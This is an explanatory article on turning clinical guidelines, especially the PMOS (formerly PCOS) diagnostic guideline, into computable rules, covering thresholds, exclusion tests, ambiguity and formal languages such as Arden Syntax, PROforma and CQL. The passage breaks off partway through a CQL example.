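# Turning clinical guidelines into step-by-step diagnostic programs for AI, including required steps that rule out other causes

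## What a clinical guideline says and what it means to execute one

A clinical guideline advises doctors and patients on the care of a particular condition. *Adapting Clinical Guidelines for the Digital Age*, a web page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the usual definition of guidelines as systematically developed statements, based on the latest evidence, that help practitioners and patients make decisions about health care. Medical societies and public bodies write most guidelines as long prose documents, and the CDC acknowledges on the same page that this format can make them hard to follow.

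Executing a guideline means having a computer carry out its steps on one patient's data. For the diagnostic part, the program takes in symptoms, examination findings and test results and reports whether the patient meets the criteria, does not meet them, or needs another test to settle the question. "Encoding" means both the version of the rules that the computer runs and the work of producing it.

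Guideline panels write for doctors, who can fill in what the text leaves out. Doctors already know that a normal thyroid test from six years ago is weak evidence about the thyroid today, and they can judge what "if clinically indicated" means for a particular patient. A program has only the knowledge someone wrote into it. An encoding's fidelity is how closely it keeps the guideline's meaning, and fidelity can be lost at every stage of the work.

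### Recommendations and criteria

Polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), officially renamed polyendocrine metabolic ovarian syndrome (PMOS) in May 2026, is a hormonal condition that affects about one in eight women of reproductive age. Monash University's *International Evidence-based Guideline* (2023) covers its diagnosis and treatment. In *Recommendations from the 2023 International Evidence-based Guideline*, Teede, Tay and colleagues (2023) count 254 items in the guideline. Of these, 77 are evidence-based recommendations, for which the panel found enough research to decide. Another 54 are consensus recommendations, which the panel agreed on without adequate research. The remaining 123 are practice points on matters that came up in discussion, for which nobody searched the evidence.

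The wording also indicates a recommendation's grade. "Should" means the benefits exceed the harms, and "could" means the evidence is limited or the balance is unclear. "Should not" can mean either that appropriate evidence is lacking or that harm may outweigh benefit.

A recommendation is advice about what to do, such as which form of testosterone to measure. A diagnostic criterion is a condition that a patient satisfies or fails, such as having irregular cycles. Most of the 254 items have no place in a diagnostic program, since they concern mental health, lifestyle, drugs or fertility treatment. A more serious problem is that a program encoding only the numbered items would miss the central diagnostic rule and the blood tests that rule out other diseases. These appear in a "context statement" before the recommendations and in a flow chart at the back, which a practice point refers to.

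Researchers write classification criteria to select uniform groups of patients for studies, although these criteria look much like diagnostic criteria. Johnson, Neogi and colleagues explain in *The American College of Rheumatology Updated Recommended Methods* (2026) that classification criteria concentrate on a disease's key features and usually favour specificity, so that few people without the disease enter a trial. As a result, they can miss patients with rare or partial presentations. The college does not support using them for diagnosis, which it leaves to the physician's judgement, and it tells insurers not to restrict treatment based on them.

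Classification criteria are easy to turn into programs because they are already written as explicit rules. The lupus criteria require a positive antibody test before any others are applied, and the rheumatoid arthritis criteria add up points and require at least six. A program could follow either set without trouble, but its result would classify the patient for research rather than answer the doctor's clinical question.

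### Ruling out other causes

Different diseases can produce the same findings. A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, and also the work of narrowing that list. An alternative condition is any condition on the list other than the diagnosis being considered. A diagnosis of exclusion is one that a doctor may make only after ruling out the alternatives. PMOS is a diagnosis of exclusion even though it has positive features of its own, because thyroid disease, some adrenal disorders and a few tumours can also disturb the menstrual cycle or raise androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone.

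A diagnostic workflow for PMOS therefore needs inclusion criteria, which are the findings that must be present before the diagnosis is considered, and then an exclusion step, which must rule out named alternative conditions before the diagnosis is accepted. This step is more demanding than what Johnson and colleagues call an exclusion criterion, an item whose presence bars a patient from classification. A program can skip an exclusion criterion if the record doesn't mention it, whereas an exclusion step requires that someone has checked for the alternative conditions.

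### Decision support, rule engines and language models

Software that helps clinicians make decisions is called clinical decision support. Qualis Health's *Clinical Decision Support* quotes a broad definition, covering any process that applies organised clinical knowledge and patient information to health decisions. This includes both pop-up reminders and full diagnostic programs.

A rule engine is software that applies fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input. A language model is an AI system trained on text that reads and writes natural language. Unlike a rule engine, it can process a guideline's prose or a doctor's free-text notes, but it may answer the same question differently on different occasions or skip a step without any sign. Some designs combine the two. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) uses a language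 model to turn diagnostic guidelines from NICE, which issues guidance for the health service in England, into logical rules. A reasoning engine, a kind of rule engine, then applies those rules to a patient's case.

### Four levels from prose to code

In 2011, Boxwala and colleagues proposed dividing the path from a written guideline to running software into four levels. People who build computable guidelines still use these levels, and the last column of the table applies them to PMOS.

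| Level | Form | Usual author | PMOS example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Narrative | Prose for human readers | Guideline developer | The chapter on diagnosis |
| 2. Semi-structured | Organised text, flow diagram or decision tree | Clinical expert | A chart with a box for each test |
| 3. Structured | Coded content that a computer can interpret | Knowledge engineer | "Cycle longer than 35 days", with each term tied to a standard code |
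| 4. Executable | Code for one decision support system | Software implementer | A rule that reads prolactin results in one hospital's records |

The division of labour in the table comes from *Data in Diabetic Foot Care*, which also rates how shareable each level is. Knowledge at the first three levels suits any site, but knowledge at the executable level can hardly be shared. *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiovascular Risk-Reduction* explains that executable code is hard to share because it often contains local codes for data items, details of local services and features specific to one user interface.

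HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, an implementation guide from the main standards body for health data, treats the levels as a continuum and notes that published guidelines often contain diagrams that lean towards level 2. The flow chart in the PMOS guideline is an example. The eCQI Resource Center, a US government site on electronic quality measurement, warns that some subjectivity of interpretation may remain even at level 3.

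Much of the interest in level 3 comes from a wish to translate each guideline only once. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's *Computable Guidelines Presentation* estimates that there are tens to hundreds of separate translations of guidelines into decision support, with hundreds to thousands more on the way to patient care. Each translation is a chance to misread the text. The CDC's alternative, quoted in the eCQI Resource Center's *Standards-based Clinical Practice Guidelines for the Digital Age*, is "one faithful representation" of the written guideline, which sites may then implement in many ways.

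### The diagnostic content of the PMOS guideline

An adult needs two of three features:

- irregular cycles or other evidence of failing ovulation;
- androgen excess, either clinical (visible on the body) or biochemical (measurable in blood);
- polycystic ovaries on ultrasound or, since 2023, a raised level of anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH), which small follicles in the ovary secrete.

An adolescent must meet both of the first two criteria. The appearance of the ovaries and the AMH level do not count within eight years of the first period, because healthy young women often have the same findings.

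*Algorithm 1* (2023), a flow chart from the Monash Centre for Health Research and Implementation (MCHRI), orders the tests so that many patients don't need all of them.

1. A patient with irregular cycles and clinical androgen excess has the diagnosis, subject to the exclusion of other causes.
2. If there are no clinical signs of androgen excess, the doctor measures androgens in blood. A raised level together with irregular cycles leads to the same result, again subject to exclusion.
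3. If only one of the two features is present, an adult has an ultrasound or an AMH test, and a positive result completes the pair, subject to exclusion. An adolescent has neither test. She counts as "at risk", and her doctor reassesses her later.

A program that follows this chart needs more outputs than yes and no. It also has to avoid ordering some tests. The panel advises against doing both ultrasound and AMH, because two chances of a positive result would lead to too many diagnoses.

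The threshold for an irregular cycle depends on the time since the first period.

| Time since first period | Cycles count as irregular if |
|---|---|
| Under 1 year | No threshold; irregularity is normal |
| 1 to 3 years | Shorter than 21 or longer than 45 days |
| 3 years to perimenopause | Shorter than 21 or longer than 35 days, or fewer than 8 a year |
| Any time after the first year | Any single cycle exceeds 90 days |

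A girl also meets the criterion if she has not had a period by age 15 or within three years of the start of breast development. Regular cycles do not rule out ovulatory dysfunction. *Approach to the Patient* (Joham, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 40% of patients with androgen excess and apparently regular cycles have ovulatory dysfunction, which a progesterone test can reveal.

The main clinical sign of androgen excess is hirsutism, hair growth in a male pattern. Doctors score it on the modified Ferriman-Gallwey scale, which gives each of nine body areas 0 to 4 points. The panel's recommendation sets the threshold at a total of 4 to 6, "depending on ethnicity", without giving a figure for any ethnic group. Earlier advice used 8. Joham and colleagues trace that number to a misreading of the original study, in which 8 was the 95th percentile of a presumably mostly white sample.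 Acne or hair loss without hirsutism is a weak sign of androgen excess in adults, and in adolescents only severe acne counts. The guideline relies on each laboratory's reference range for blood androgen levels. The contraceptive pill makes these results very hard to interpret, so a patient who must have the test has to stop taking the pill at least three months beforehand.

On ultrasound, the threshold is 20 or more follicles in at least one ovary, or an ovarian volume of at least 10 ml if the image does not allow a full count. For AMH, Piltonen, Viita-aho and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Utility of Serum Anti-Müllerian Hormone Measurement* that no single cut-off exists, because levels vary with age, weight, ethnicity and the laboratory's kit. Their survey includes a Finnish study of 2,917 women aged 31 that tried four cut-offs between 3.2 and 10.35 ng/mL. The share of women with the diagnosis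 ranged from 5.9% at the highest cut-off to 13.6% at the lowest. A programmer who chose a plausible cut-off where the guideline gives none could therefore more than double the number of diagnoses.

The exclusion part of the guideline is short. Doctors must rule out three alternative conditions by blood test:

- thyroid disease, by measuring thyroid stimulating hormone (TSH);
- hyperprolactinaemia, an excess of the hormone prolactin, by measuring prolactin;
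- non-classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia, an inherited enzyme defect that makes the adrenal glands overproduce androgens, by measuring 17-hydroxyprogesterone.

Every patient needs a test for the adrenal disorder because, as Joham and colleagues point out, doctors cannot tell it from PMOS by examination. The sample should come from the first half of the cycle, before ovulation.

Rarer causes call for clinical judgement. The guideline's context statement recommends further evaluation for patients whose periods have stopped or whose features are more severe. Clinicians then consider Cushing's disease (an excess of cortisol), androgen-producing tumours, and hypogonadotropic hypogonadism, in which the brain sends the ovaries too weak a signal, often after heavy exercise or weight loss. Very high androgen levels are a warning, but some tumours raise them only mildly, so how quickly symptoms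 appeared matters as much as the laboratory value.

The guideline's lists of routine tests differ slightly, because MCHRI's flow chart includes a fourth test, follicle stimulating hormone (FSH), that the context statement omits. The context statement also refers clinicians to other guidelines for diagnosing the alternative conditions and gives no cut-off values, so whoever encodes the guideline has to find these elsewhere.

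The Monash team reissued the guideline under the condition's new name, PMOS, with its recommendations unchanged. According to MCHRI's *Why the name needed to change*, the old name, PCOS, implied pathological cysts that are not a feature of the condition, and this contributed to missed and delayed diagnoses. Focus on Reproduction's *PCOS is renamed following unprecedented international consensus* describes 14 years of collaboration involving more than 22,000 patients and health professionals. Both names will remain in use for three years, which matters for software that searches health records by name or code. The 2028 edition of the guideline will use PMOS alone.

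To encode such a guideline, a team first extracts explicit rules from the prose, including those that the panel left to the reader's common sense. It then chooses one of the formal languages developed over the past several decades. To write the exclusion step in that language, the team must decide what evidence is enough to rule out each alternative. A language model can draft much of the encoding, which clinicians and software then check against the guideline. The program then has to run on real patient records, where a result may be missing, old or recorded only in a free-text note. The team tests the program on cases with known answers before any clinic relies on it, and repeats the process when the panel revises the guideline.

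## Extracting explicit rules from guideline text

Most of the work of encoding a guideline comes before coding, when someone turns the panel's prose into rules explicit enough that two people applying them to the same patient would reach the same result.

Richard Shiffman of Yale and his colleagues built templates that take guideline developers through a recommendation one question at a time. Healthcare Innovation's *Translating Clinical Guidelines into Decision Support Rules* lists the questions: under what circumstances, who, with what level of obligation, to do what, to whom, and how and why. An encoder can ask the same questions of a finished guideline to find gaps in the text.

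### Taking one decision apart

The encoder starts by isolating one decision. The diagnostic part of the PMOS guideline mixes decisions about whether the patient has the features of the condition, which test to do next, and whether another disease explains the findings. Each decision has its own conditions, and a rule that covers two decisions at once is hard to check.

The next step is to list the decision's atomic conditions, which are either true or false for a patient and cannot usefully be split further. In PMOS, for example, "irregular cycles" for a woman of 30 splits into four conditions, any one of which is enough: cycles shorter than 21 days, cycles longer than 35 days, fewer than eight cycles a year, or a single cycle of more than 90 days. Each atomic condition then needs a threshold, a unit, a time window and a source for the value.

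| Condition | Threshold and unit | Source of the value | What the encoder must still settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long cycles | More than 35 days | Patient's history | How many long cycles count, and over what period |
| Hirsutism | 4 to 6 points out of 36 | Examination | Which number applies to this patient |
| Raised testosterone | Laboratory's reference range | Blood test, at least three months off the pill | Whether total, free or both must be raised |
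| Polycystic ovaries | 20 or more follicles in one ovary | Ultrasound | How old a scan may be |

Encoders should take particular care with boundary values and copy them from the guideline itself. In their review of PMOS diagnosis, Joham and colleagues require more than 20 follicles or an ovarian volume of more than 10 ml, but the guideline panel also accepts exactly 20 follicles or exactly 10 ml. A program built from the review would wrongly reject a count of exactly 20. The review also gives one cycle limit for girls less than three years after their first period and another for those more than three years after it, so neither applies to a girl at exactly three years. This is unlikely to trouble a doctor, but a program could return no result.

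### Recording the strength of a recommendation

The encoder records the strength of each recommendation separately from its conditions, because the software should treat "must", "should" and "consider" differently. A required test can block the next step until someone has done it. An optional test should appear as a suggestion that the doctor may decline.

Androgen testing in PMOS shows why the difference between "should" and "could consider" matters. The panel says that doctors should measure testosterone and "could consider" two further hormones, androstenedione and DHEAS, if testosterone is not raised. Joham and colleagues report that measuring these two may raise the proportion of patients classed as having androgen excess by 10% to 15%. An encoder who made the extra tests compulsory would therefore increase diagnoses without changing any threshold. Leaving the tests out would also be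 wrong, because the panel allows them.

Guidelines use different words to express the strength of a recommendation. The *Allergic Rhinitis and Its Impact on Asthma (ARIA)‐EAACI Guidelines* use "we recommend" for a strong recommendation and "we suggest" for a conditional one, whereas the PMOS panel uses "should" and "could". Even when a guideline defines its terms, their meaning can be unclear. *Evidence-informed language*, a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, notes that guideline writers seem to have no consensus on how often they expect readers to act on a given wording. The encoder should record the panel's original wording with the assigned strength so that a reviewer can question the translation.

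### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

Guideline text can fail to determine a rule because it is ambiguous, vague or incomplete. Yu, Pacheco and colleagues (2022), in *Under-specification as the source of ambiguity and vagueness*, call a statement ambiguous if it has several legitimate interpretations. Their example is a request for patients "40 years of age or older", which does not specify when the patient must be 40. A vague term, such as "tall" or "young", has fuzzy boundaries. Text is incomplete if it has no rule for a case that will come up.

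The testosterone recommendation doesn't make clear whether one raised result is enough. It is to use total and free testosterone, the free part being the fraction not bound to proteins in the blood, but a patient's free testosterone can be raised while her total is normal. The follow-up advice applies "if testosterone or free testosterone is not elevated", which could mean that either result is normal or that both are. Accepting one raised result makes better sense, because requiring both would send a patient who already has a raised result for two less specific tests.

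Only "severe acne" counts in adolescents, but the term is vague. The line between severe and mild acne is a matter of judgement, and it is not obvious whether moderate acne should be classed as severe.

Guideline text does not always cover every case. For example, the advice against doing both an ultrasound and an AMH test gives no way to combine a normal scan with a raised AMH, though some patients arrive with both results, perhaps from two clinics.

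An encoder can ask the guideline panel what it meant, choose an interpretation and document it, or leave the judgement to a clinician when the program runs. Asking works well for the testosterone question, since the panel probably had one meaning in mind. It may not help with acne, because the panel may never have had a sharper boundary in mind. The program can instead ask the doctor whether the acne is severe and store the answer as that doctor's judgement, but two doctors may answer differently about the same patient. Adopting a published acne scale would make the answers more consistent, but it would add a rule that the panel never approved.

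The panel advised against double testing to avoid overdiagnosis, which a program would cause if it accepted whichever result was positive when the scan and AMH test conflict. The cautious choice is therefore to treat the feature as unsettled and refer the case to a clinician. Whatever the choice, the encoder should record the passage, the possible readings, the one chosen and the reason, so that others can tell which parts of the program came from the panel.

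Guideline authors can spare encoders some of this work. In *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)*, Gupta and Kastner (2021) advise authors who are deliberately vague, for example because evidence is lacking, to say so and explain why. They rewrite advice that "infrequent" blood glucose testing is appropriate for some people with diabetes as a recommendation to test once or twice a week, with a note that the figure is based on consensus because the evidence was insufficient to set one. In a study by Grol and colleagues, cited in *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, Dutch general practitioners also followed clear recommendations more often than vague ones (67% versus 35% of the time).

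### The PMOS inclusion table

A decision table lists each combination of conditions in its own row, with the result. With *n* yes-or-no conditions, the table has 2ⁿ rows, so the three PMOS features give eight. A missing branch shows up as a row without a result.

| Irregular cycles | Androgen excess | Polycystic ovaries or raised AMH | Adult | Adolescent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Meets criteria (phenotype A) | Meets criteria |
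| Yes | Yes | No | Meets criteria (phenotype B) | Meets criteria |
| No | Yes | Yes | Meets criteria (phenotype C) | At risk |
| Yes | No | Yes | Meets criteria (phenotype D) | At risk |
| Yes | No | No | Does not meet | At risk |
| No | Yes | No | Does not meet | At risk |
| No | No | Yes | Does not meet | Does not meet |
| No | No | No | Does not meet | Does not meet |

Four of the eight combinations qualify in adults, and clinicians know them as phenotypes A to D. The table can only show whether a patient meets the criteria, because the exclusion step comes afterward. The adolescent column ignores the third feature, so its eight rows contain only four different cases.

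The table covers only patients for whom all three features have been checked, which is seldom the case at the first visit. If each feature can also be "not tested", there are 3³ = 27 combinations. An adult qualifies in the seven with at least two features present and fails to qualify in the seven with at least two absent. The other 13 are undecided, and for each the program has to name the next test. A woman with irregular cycles and hirsutism already qualifies without an ultrasound. The program cannot determine whether she has phenotype A or B, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on that.

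To choose the next test, a program needs the order of the tests as well as a list of them. For a woman whose only finding is irregular cycles, Joham and colleagues suggest assessing the ovaries "and/or" circulating androgens. That wording doesn't specify an order, but the guideline's flow chart puts the androgen test first.

Some patients in the sixth row, androgen excess alone, have apparently regular cycles but do not ovulate normally, so they belong in the second row. A "no" based on the patient's own account of her cycles is therefore less reliable than one based on a progesterone test. Before returning "does not meet" for this row, the program should prompt the doctor to consider that test.

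### One cut-off that is several rules

The recommended hirsutism threshold of 4 to 6 points, "depending on ethnicity", translates into at least three rules, with cut-offs of 4, 5 and 6, plus a table that assigns each patient to one of them. The guideline lacks this table, which would need an entry for every ethnic group and for patients with mixed or unrecorded ancestry.

The choice of cut-off matters for anyone who scores 4 or 5. A woman with irregular cycles and a score of 5 meets the criteria at once if the cut-off is 4 or 5. If the cut-off is 6, she has no clinical sign, so she needs a blood test for androgens and, if that is normal, an ultrasound or AMH test. She then gets the diagnosis only if one of these tests is abnormal.

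The research does not supply the missing table. Joham and colleagues describe analyses that looked for natural groupings in hair scores among women who had not sought medical help, and found minimum cut-offs between 3 and 5. An international study is still working out values for different ethnic populations. Ferriman, who helped devise the scale, preferred to classify women scoring above 4 as hirsute and those scoring below 4 as not hirsute, which leaves a score of exactly 4 unclassified.

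An encoder can still write a defensible rule from the text alone. Every reading counts a score of 6 or more as hirsutism, and none counts a score below 4. For a score of 4 or 5, the program can request a blood androgen test, since the panel considers these tests most useful in patients with minimal or no clinical signs. This adds some blood tests but avoids inventing a cutoff for any ethnic group.

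The panel notes that self-treatment is common, so a low score after waxing or laser treatment should not count as a "no". A patient who declines a full examination can score herself, but several studies found that self-scoring had low specificity or differed markedly from a clinician's score. Joham and colleagues report better results from asking the patient whether she has excess unwanted male-pattern hair. A program that accepts a clinician's score, a self-score or an answer to that question needs to store which one it received.

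### What changes with age

Both the rule and its numbers change with age. Several of these changes depend on the time since the first menstrual period, so a date of birth is not enough and the program also needs the date of that period.

Joham and colleagues write in one place that polycystic ovaries should not count towards a diagnosis within eight years of the first period, but in another they limit this rule to adolescents. The two wordings lead to different rules for a 20-year-old woman whose first period came at 14. Under the first, she needs both of the other features, as a teenager would. Under the second, the adult rule applies, and an ultrasound could supply the second of the two features she needs. The reason for the restriction favours the first wording. Up to 40% of healthy girls have polycystic ovaries two years after their first period, and AMH peaks only in the mid-twenties,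 so nothing relevant changes at 18.

A doctor should reassess an adolescent classified as "at risk" eight years after her first period, so the program also has to store a date to run again.

### How far encoders disagree

The best counts of these problems come from related work on phenotype algorithms, which are rules for finding patients with a particular condition in health records. In eMERGE, a research network that combines medical records with genetics, one institution writes the algorithm in prose and others turn it into code, asking questions on a shared website. Yu and colleagues read 664 messages about 34 of these algorithms. They used 14 of the algorithms to develop categories of problem, and pairs of annotators then labelled the messages about the other 20. No annotator handled an algorithm from their own institution.

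Of the 481 messages about those 20 algorithms, 253 were requests for clarification, which raised 304 separate problems. The largest group, with 47 problems, concerned the attributes of a variable. One implementer asked whether "bilirubin" meant total, conjugated, unconjugated or all of them, much like the testosterone question in PMOS. Another 22 problems concerned which date a time limit ran from. In 17 cases the prose and the flow chart conflicted, as they do on the FSH test in the PMOS guideline.

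Only one of the 304 problems concerned a qualitative word such as "severe" or "young", most likely because implementers supply their own meaning for such words and carry on. Yu and colleagues warn that readers can ignore vagueness without noticing it. They describe an algorithm that passed its original validation although nobody had asked which body mass index values it needed, an omission that later implementers spotted. The researchers also had no access to emails or phone calls, so the true number of questions was probably higher.

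Fewer studies have directly compared encodings of guidelines. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies, including one in which Georg and colleagues compared two sets of rules for treating high blood pressure. One set came from a structured mark-up of the guideline text and the other from manual encoding. They contained 104 and 98 rules, but only 37% of the logic was identical. Because the methods differed, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap was due to the people doing the encoding. Researchers have also filmed two medical informaticians encoding two guidelines in an older and a newer version of the same formal language. The newer version produced more detailed and less ambiguous encodings, so some of the variation depends on the tools.

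Guidelines can also leave many cases unaddressed. Altammami and colleagues cite work by Bouaud and colleagues, also on high blood pressure, in which guidelines explicitly covered only 12.6% of the theoretically possible patient profiles, though they covered 55% of patients. The PMOS guideline does better on coverage because its two-of-three rule gives a result for every combination of features, but it has gaps in how it defines those features.

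### Judging whether a guideline can be implemented

An encoder can check for these problems systematically before starting. *The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)* (Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) presents a checklist of 31 questions. Seven concern the guideline as a whole, 20 apply to each recommendation, and four optional ones cover how easily software could carry the recommendation out. A team answers each question "yes", "no", "don't know" or "not applicable", and records each "no" as a barrier on a summary sheet, which has room for a remedy. The developers tried a total score but dropped it because the questions were not equally important.

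The two most important properties of a recommendation are decidability, meaning readers can tell exactly when it applies, and executability, meaning they can tell exactly what to do. The PMOS instruction to measure TSH in every patient has both. The advice to evaluate patients further if their features are "more severe" is weak on both, because it gives no threshold for severity and doesn't specify which evaluations to do.

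Shiffman and colleagues tried GLIA on a draft guideline for fluid in children's ears. The draft included an instruction to record certain findings during the "initial assessment". The team pointed out that clinicians can't reliably tell which assessment is the initial one in continuing care. Another part of the draft called for the same findings at every visit. The published version says "at each assessment".

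There is less evidence for the GLIA checklist itself. At a 2002 conference, two groups of experts ranked three recommendations by how hard they would be to implement, and their rankings agreed. GLIA ratings later matched that ranking, but the checklist's developers did the rating themselves. They had not yet established whether different raters reach the same answers or whether a good rating predicts successful use. Rating 15 recommendations can also take each person several hours, not counting time spent discussing disagreements.

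GLIA helps most after a panel has drafted its recommendations and before its members become attached to the wording. *Development of computable guidelines*, a more recent project, is also meant for guideline writers. It adds nine components on computable recommendations to an existing checklist for guideline development. The next opportunity to correct the wording in the PMOS guideline itself is the 2028 edition.

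## Choosing a formal language for the rules

Once the rules are explicit, the encoder has to write them in a formal language that a machine can run. These languages differ in what they can express, and simple if-then statements can't express everything in the PMOS guideline.

A program for diagnosing polycystic ovary syndrome has to count, because an adult qualifies with any two of three features. Some tasks need a fixed order, such as the androgen test before the ultrasound. Others can run in parallel, because one blood sample can serve several of the tests for other diseases. The program also has to wait while a patient comes off the pill before an androgen test, make an exception for girls within eight years of their first period, and work with incomplete data, because some values will usually be missing.

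### Single decisions: Arden Syntax

Arden Syntax uses a separate small program, a Medical Logic Module, for each decision. Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center and IBM developed the language between 1989 and 1993, and HL7 published its own version in 1999. The core of a module has four parts. The data part reads values from the health record, the evoke part names the event that starts the module, the logic part reaches a conclusion, and the action part usually sends a message.

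A PMOS module might start whenever the laboratory stores a prolactin result and alert the doctor if the result is above the laboratory's upper limit. Modules can also start after a delay or at regular intervals, which would suit reassessing an adolescent later.

Arden's main weakness is how it gets data from the patient record. *A Comparison of Arden Syntax and Clinical Quality Language as Knowledge Representation* (2021) covers version 2.10, which had no constructs for standard data models or standard medical codes. Module authors write each data request in their own hospital's terms, inside curly braces, so another hospital has to rewrite those requests before it can use the module. The Arden working group planned to add a standard data model in version 3.0, which HL7 published in 2023.

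Arden can also express partial truth. If a rule requires a blood glucose level between 180 and 250, with a margin of 50 at each end, a level of 251 has a truth value of 0.98 and a level of 275 has a value of 0.5. An encoder could treat a hirsutism score of 5 in the same way, but would have to invent the truth values, because the PMOS panel gave none.

### Networks of tasks: GLIF, PROforma and Asbru

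Independent modules work well for alerts but poorly for a diagnosis that takes several visits, because no single module describes the patient's path through the guideline. Research groups therefore built languages that represent a guideline as a network of tasks.

The Guideline Interchange Format (GLIF) is the closest to a paper flow chart. *Does GEM encoding clinical practice guidelines improve the quality of knowledge bases* describes it as a flowchart of structured steps for clinical actions and decisions. Most boxes in the PMOS flow chart would each become one GLIF step.

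PROforma has four kinds of task. An enquiry requests data, a decision chooses between options, an action asks someone to do something, and a plan groups other tasks. Each option in a decision has attached arguments, which the program can show the doctor as its reasons.

PROforma separates the order of tasks from the conditions for doing them. A scheduling constraint could prevent the ultrasound from starting until the androgen test has finished, and a precondition could require that the patient has exactly one of the first two features. Finishing the androgen test would then be necessary for the ultrasound but would not be enough to start it. In one study that Altammami and colleagues review, a PROforma program for hyponatraemia (low blood sodium) agreed closely with experts. Its kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 overall and 0.80 for the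 top diagnosis.

Asbru gives the most detailed treatment of time. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* describes an Asbru guideline as a hierarchy of plans that can run in sequence, at the same time, conditionally or repeatedly. Asbru also distinguishes conditions that must already be true, such as the patient's age, from conditions that someone can bring about, such as having a test result. In PMOS, an adult's age is the first kind of condition. Being off the pill for three months is the second, so the program should arrange it instead of rejecting a patient who still takes the pill. Other conditions suspend, restart, abort or complete a plan.

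### The comparison of six models

The best-known comparison of these languages is *Comparing computer-interpretable guideline models* (Peleg, Tu and colleagues, 2003). It covered Asbru, EON, GLIF, GUIDE, PRODIGY and PROforma, all of which use task networks. Collaborators from the groups behind the models each used their own language to encode parts of two guidelines, the American College of Chest Physicians' guideline on cough and the Sixth Report of the US Joint National Committee on high blood pressure.

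The researchers compared the results on eight components and found broad agreement on how to organise plans, write logical expressions, represent the patient's record and medical concepts, and derive general findings from raw data. The models differed most in how they represented decisions, goals, clinical actions and scenarios (typical patient situations that serve as entry points to a guideline).

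Fox, Alabassi and colleagues, who work on PROforma, write in *Modelling Clinical Goals* that all six handled goals weakly. A task can finish without achieving its purpose. For example, if a laboratory loses a prolactin sample, the program may record that the nurse took blood, although nobody has ruled out excess prolactin. Fox and colleagues partly blame guideline authors, who usually leave out the reasons for a recommendation because they expect trained readers to know them.

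The comparison shows what each language could do in the hands of its own developers. It doesn't show how well a hospital's staff would manage, and the encodings did not have to work inside a larger system. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, tried a more practical test by building a blood pressure service for six community pharmacies. PROforma could express the clinical reasoning, but the team ran into three problems:

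- The program's possible recommendations, such as urgent referral or a return visit in eight weeks, were supposed to exclude one another, and PROforma had no way to enforce this.
- An argument for one option was often an argument against another, so the team had to store copies and risked updating only one of them.
- PROforma diagrams showed the order of tasks but not the conditions, so the team drew a different kind of diagram for discussions with clinicians and then translated it by hand.

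Sutton had helped to design the PROforma software that the team used, so these criticisms did not come from a rival.

### Why the early languages spread so little

Lin, Arabandi and colleagues (2023) write in *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* that Arden, GLIF, PROforma and GDL have seen "very little practical use". This understates the use of Arden, which several vendors have built into their record systems and which hospitals in at least six countries have used. The description fits the task-network languages better, since their use stayed mostly within research projects and a small number of clinical applications.

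Lin and colleagues mainly blame the gap between guideline languages and health records. A rule may refer to "raised testosterone", but each hospital stores the result under its own name and code, so someone has to match the rule's term to the local record at every site. Altammami and colleagues describe a tool that helps by generating database queries to link a GLIF guideline to a particular hospital's records.

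Another problem was that decision support and quality measurement, which checks afterwards whether patients received the recommended care, used different standards for both data and logic, according to HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1 STU 3 (1.3)*. A hospital might therefore have had to encode the same clinical rule twice. The document also lists a lack of software tools, difficult implementation and languages that were not expressive enough as problems.

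### What CQL and FHIR changed

In 2013, two US health agencies, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services and the Office of the National Coordinator, convened a group to bring the two sets of standards together. The result was Clinical Quality Language (CQL), first published in 2015. CQL covers only the logic of a rule, and a separate standard, usually FHIR, defines the structure of the patient's data.

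FHIR gives each kind of record entry a fixed structure. A laboratory result, for example, is an "Observation" with a code, a value and a date. A CQL author can request all observations whose code appears in a named value set, which is a list of codes for one clinical concept. The same request should work in any hospital that supplies FHIR data with the right codes. Unlike earlier data models, FHIR also had the support of the largest US record vendors and a federal rule requiring a standard FHIR interface.

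According to HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification*, the restrictions on these requests also let software determine which data a rule needs just by inspecting it. A hospital could then check whether its records contain the required items before installing a PMOS program. Software can also translate CQL into the Expression Logical Model, a form designed for machines, so that different engines can run the same rule.

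CQL accounts for imprecise dates, which matters for menstrual histories. Suppose one period began on 15 January and the patient remembers only that the next began in February. In a non-leap year, CQL calculates a cycle of between 17 and 44 days, so a test for whether the cycle exceeded 35 days returns unknown.

CQL can't start a rule when a new result arrives or send a message. A complete diagnostic workflow therefore also needs a FHIR PlanDefinition, a structure that contains the CQL expressions and supplies triggers, actions and their order.

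HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Specification* (2026) dates the current version, 2.0.0, to 29 July 2026. It is a trial-use release that adds features without breaking existing rules. The latest normative release is 1.5.3, most of which HL7 treats as stable, although some of it is for trial use. The eCQI Resource Center still lists 1.5.3 as the latest version.

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses both standards in its SMART Guidelines programme, which turns its recommendations into digital form. WHO first publishes a Digital Adaptation Kit, a structured description for software developers at level 2 of the four encoding levels. The next layer is a FHIR implementation guide, and WHO's *SMART Guidelines L3 SOP* calls for writing the decision logic in CQL. WHO lists 13 published products, including ones on antenatal care, HIV and tuberculosis, but none on PMOS. In the United States, the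 CDC has released its opioid prescribing advice as CQL rules that run on FHIR data.

Altammami and colleagues found only two studies that demonstrated FHIR implementation guides for guidelines, and neither tested them in routine guideline production. They conclude that it is too early to tell whether the field is converging on FHIR.

### The PMOS inclusion rule in two languages

The following is a simplified CQL version of the adult inclusion rule.

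```
library PMOSInclusion version '0.1'
using FHIR version '4.0.1'
context Patient

define "Androgen Excess":
  "Hirsutism" or "Raised Blood Androgens"

define "Ovarian Feature":
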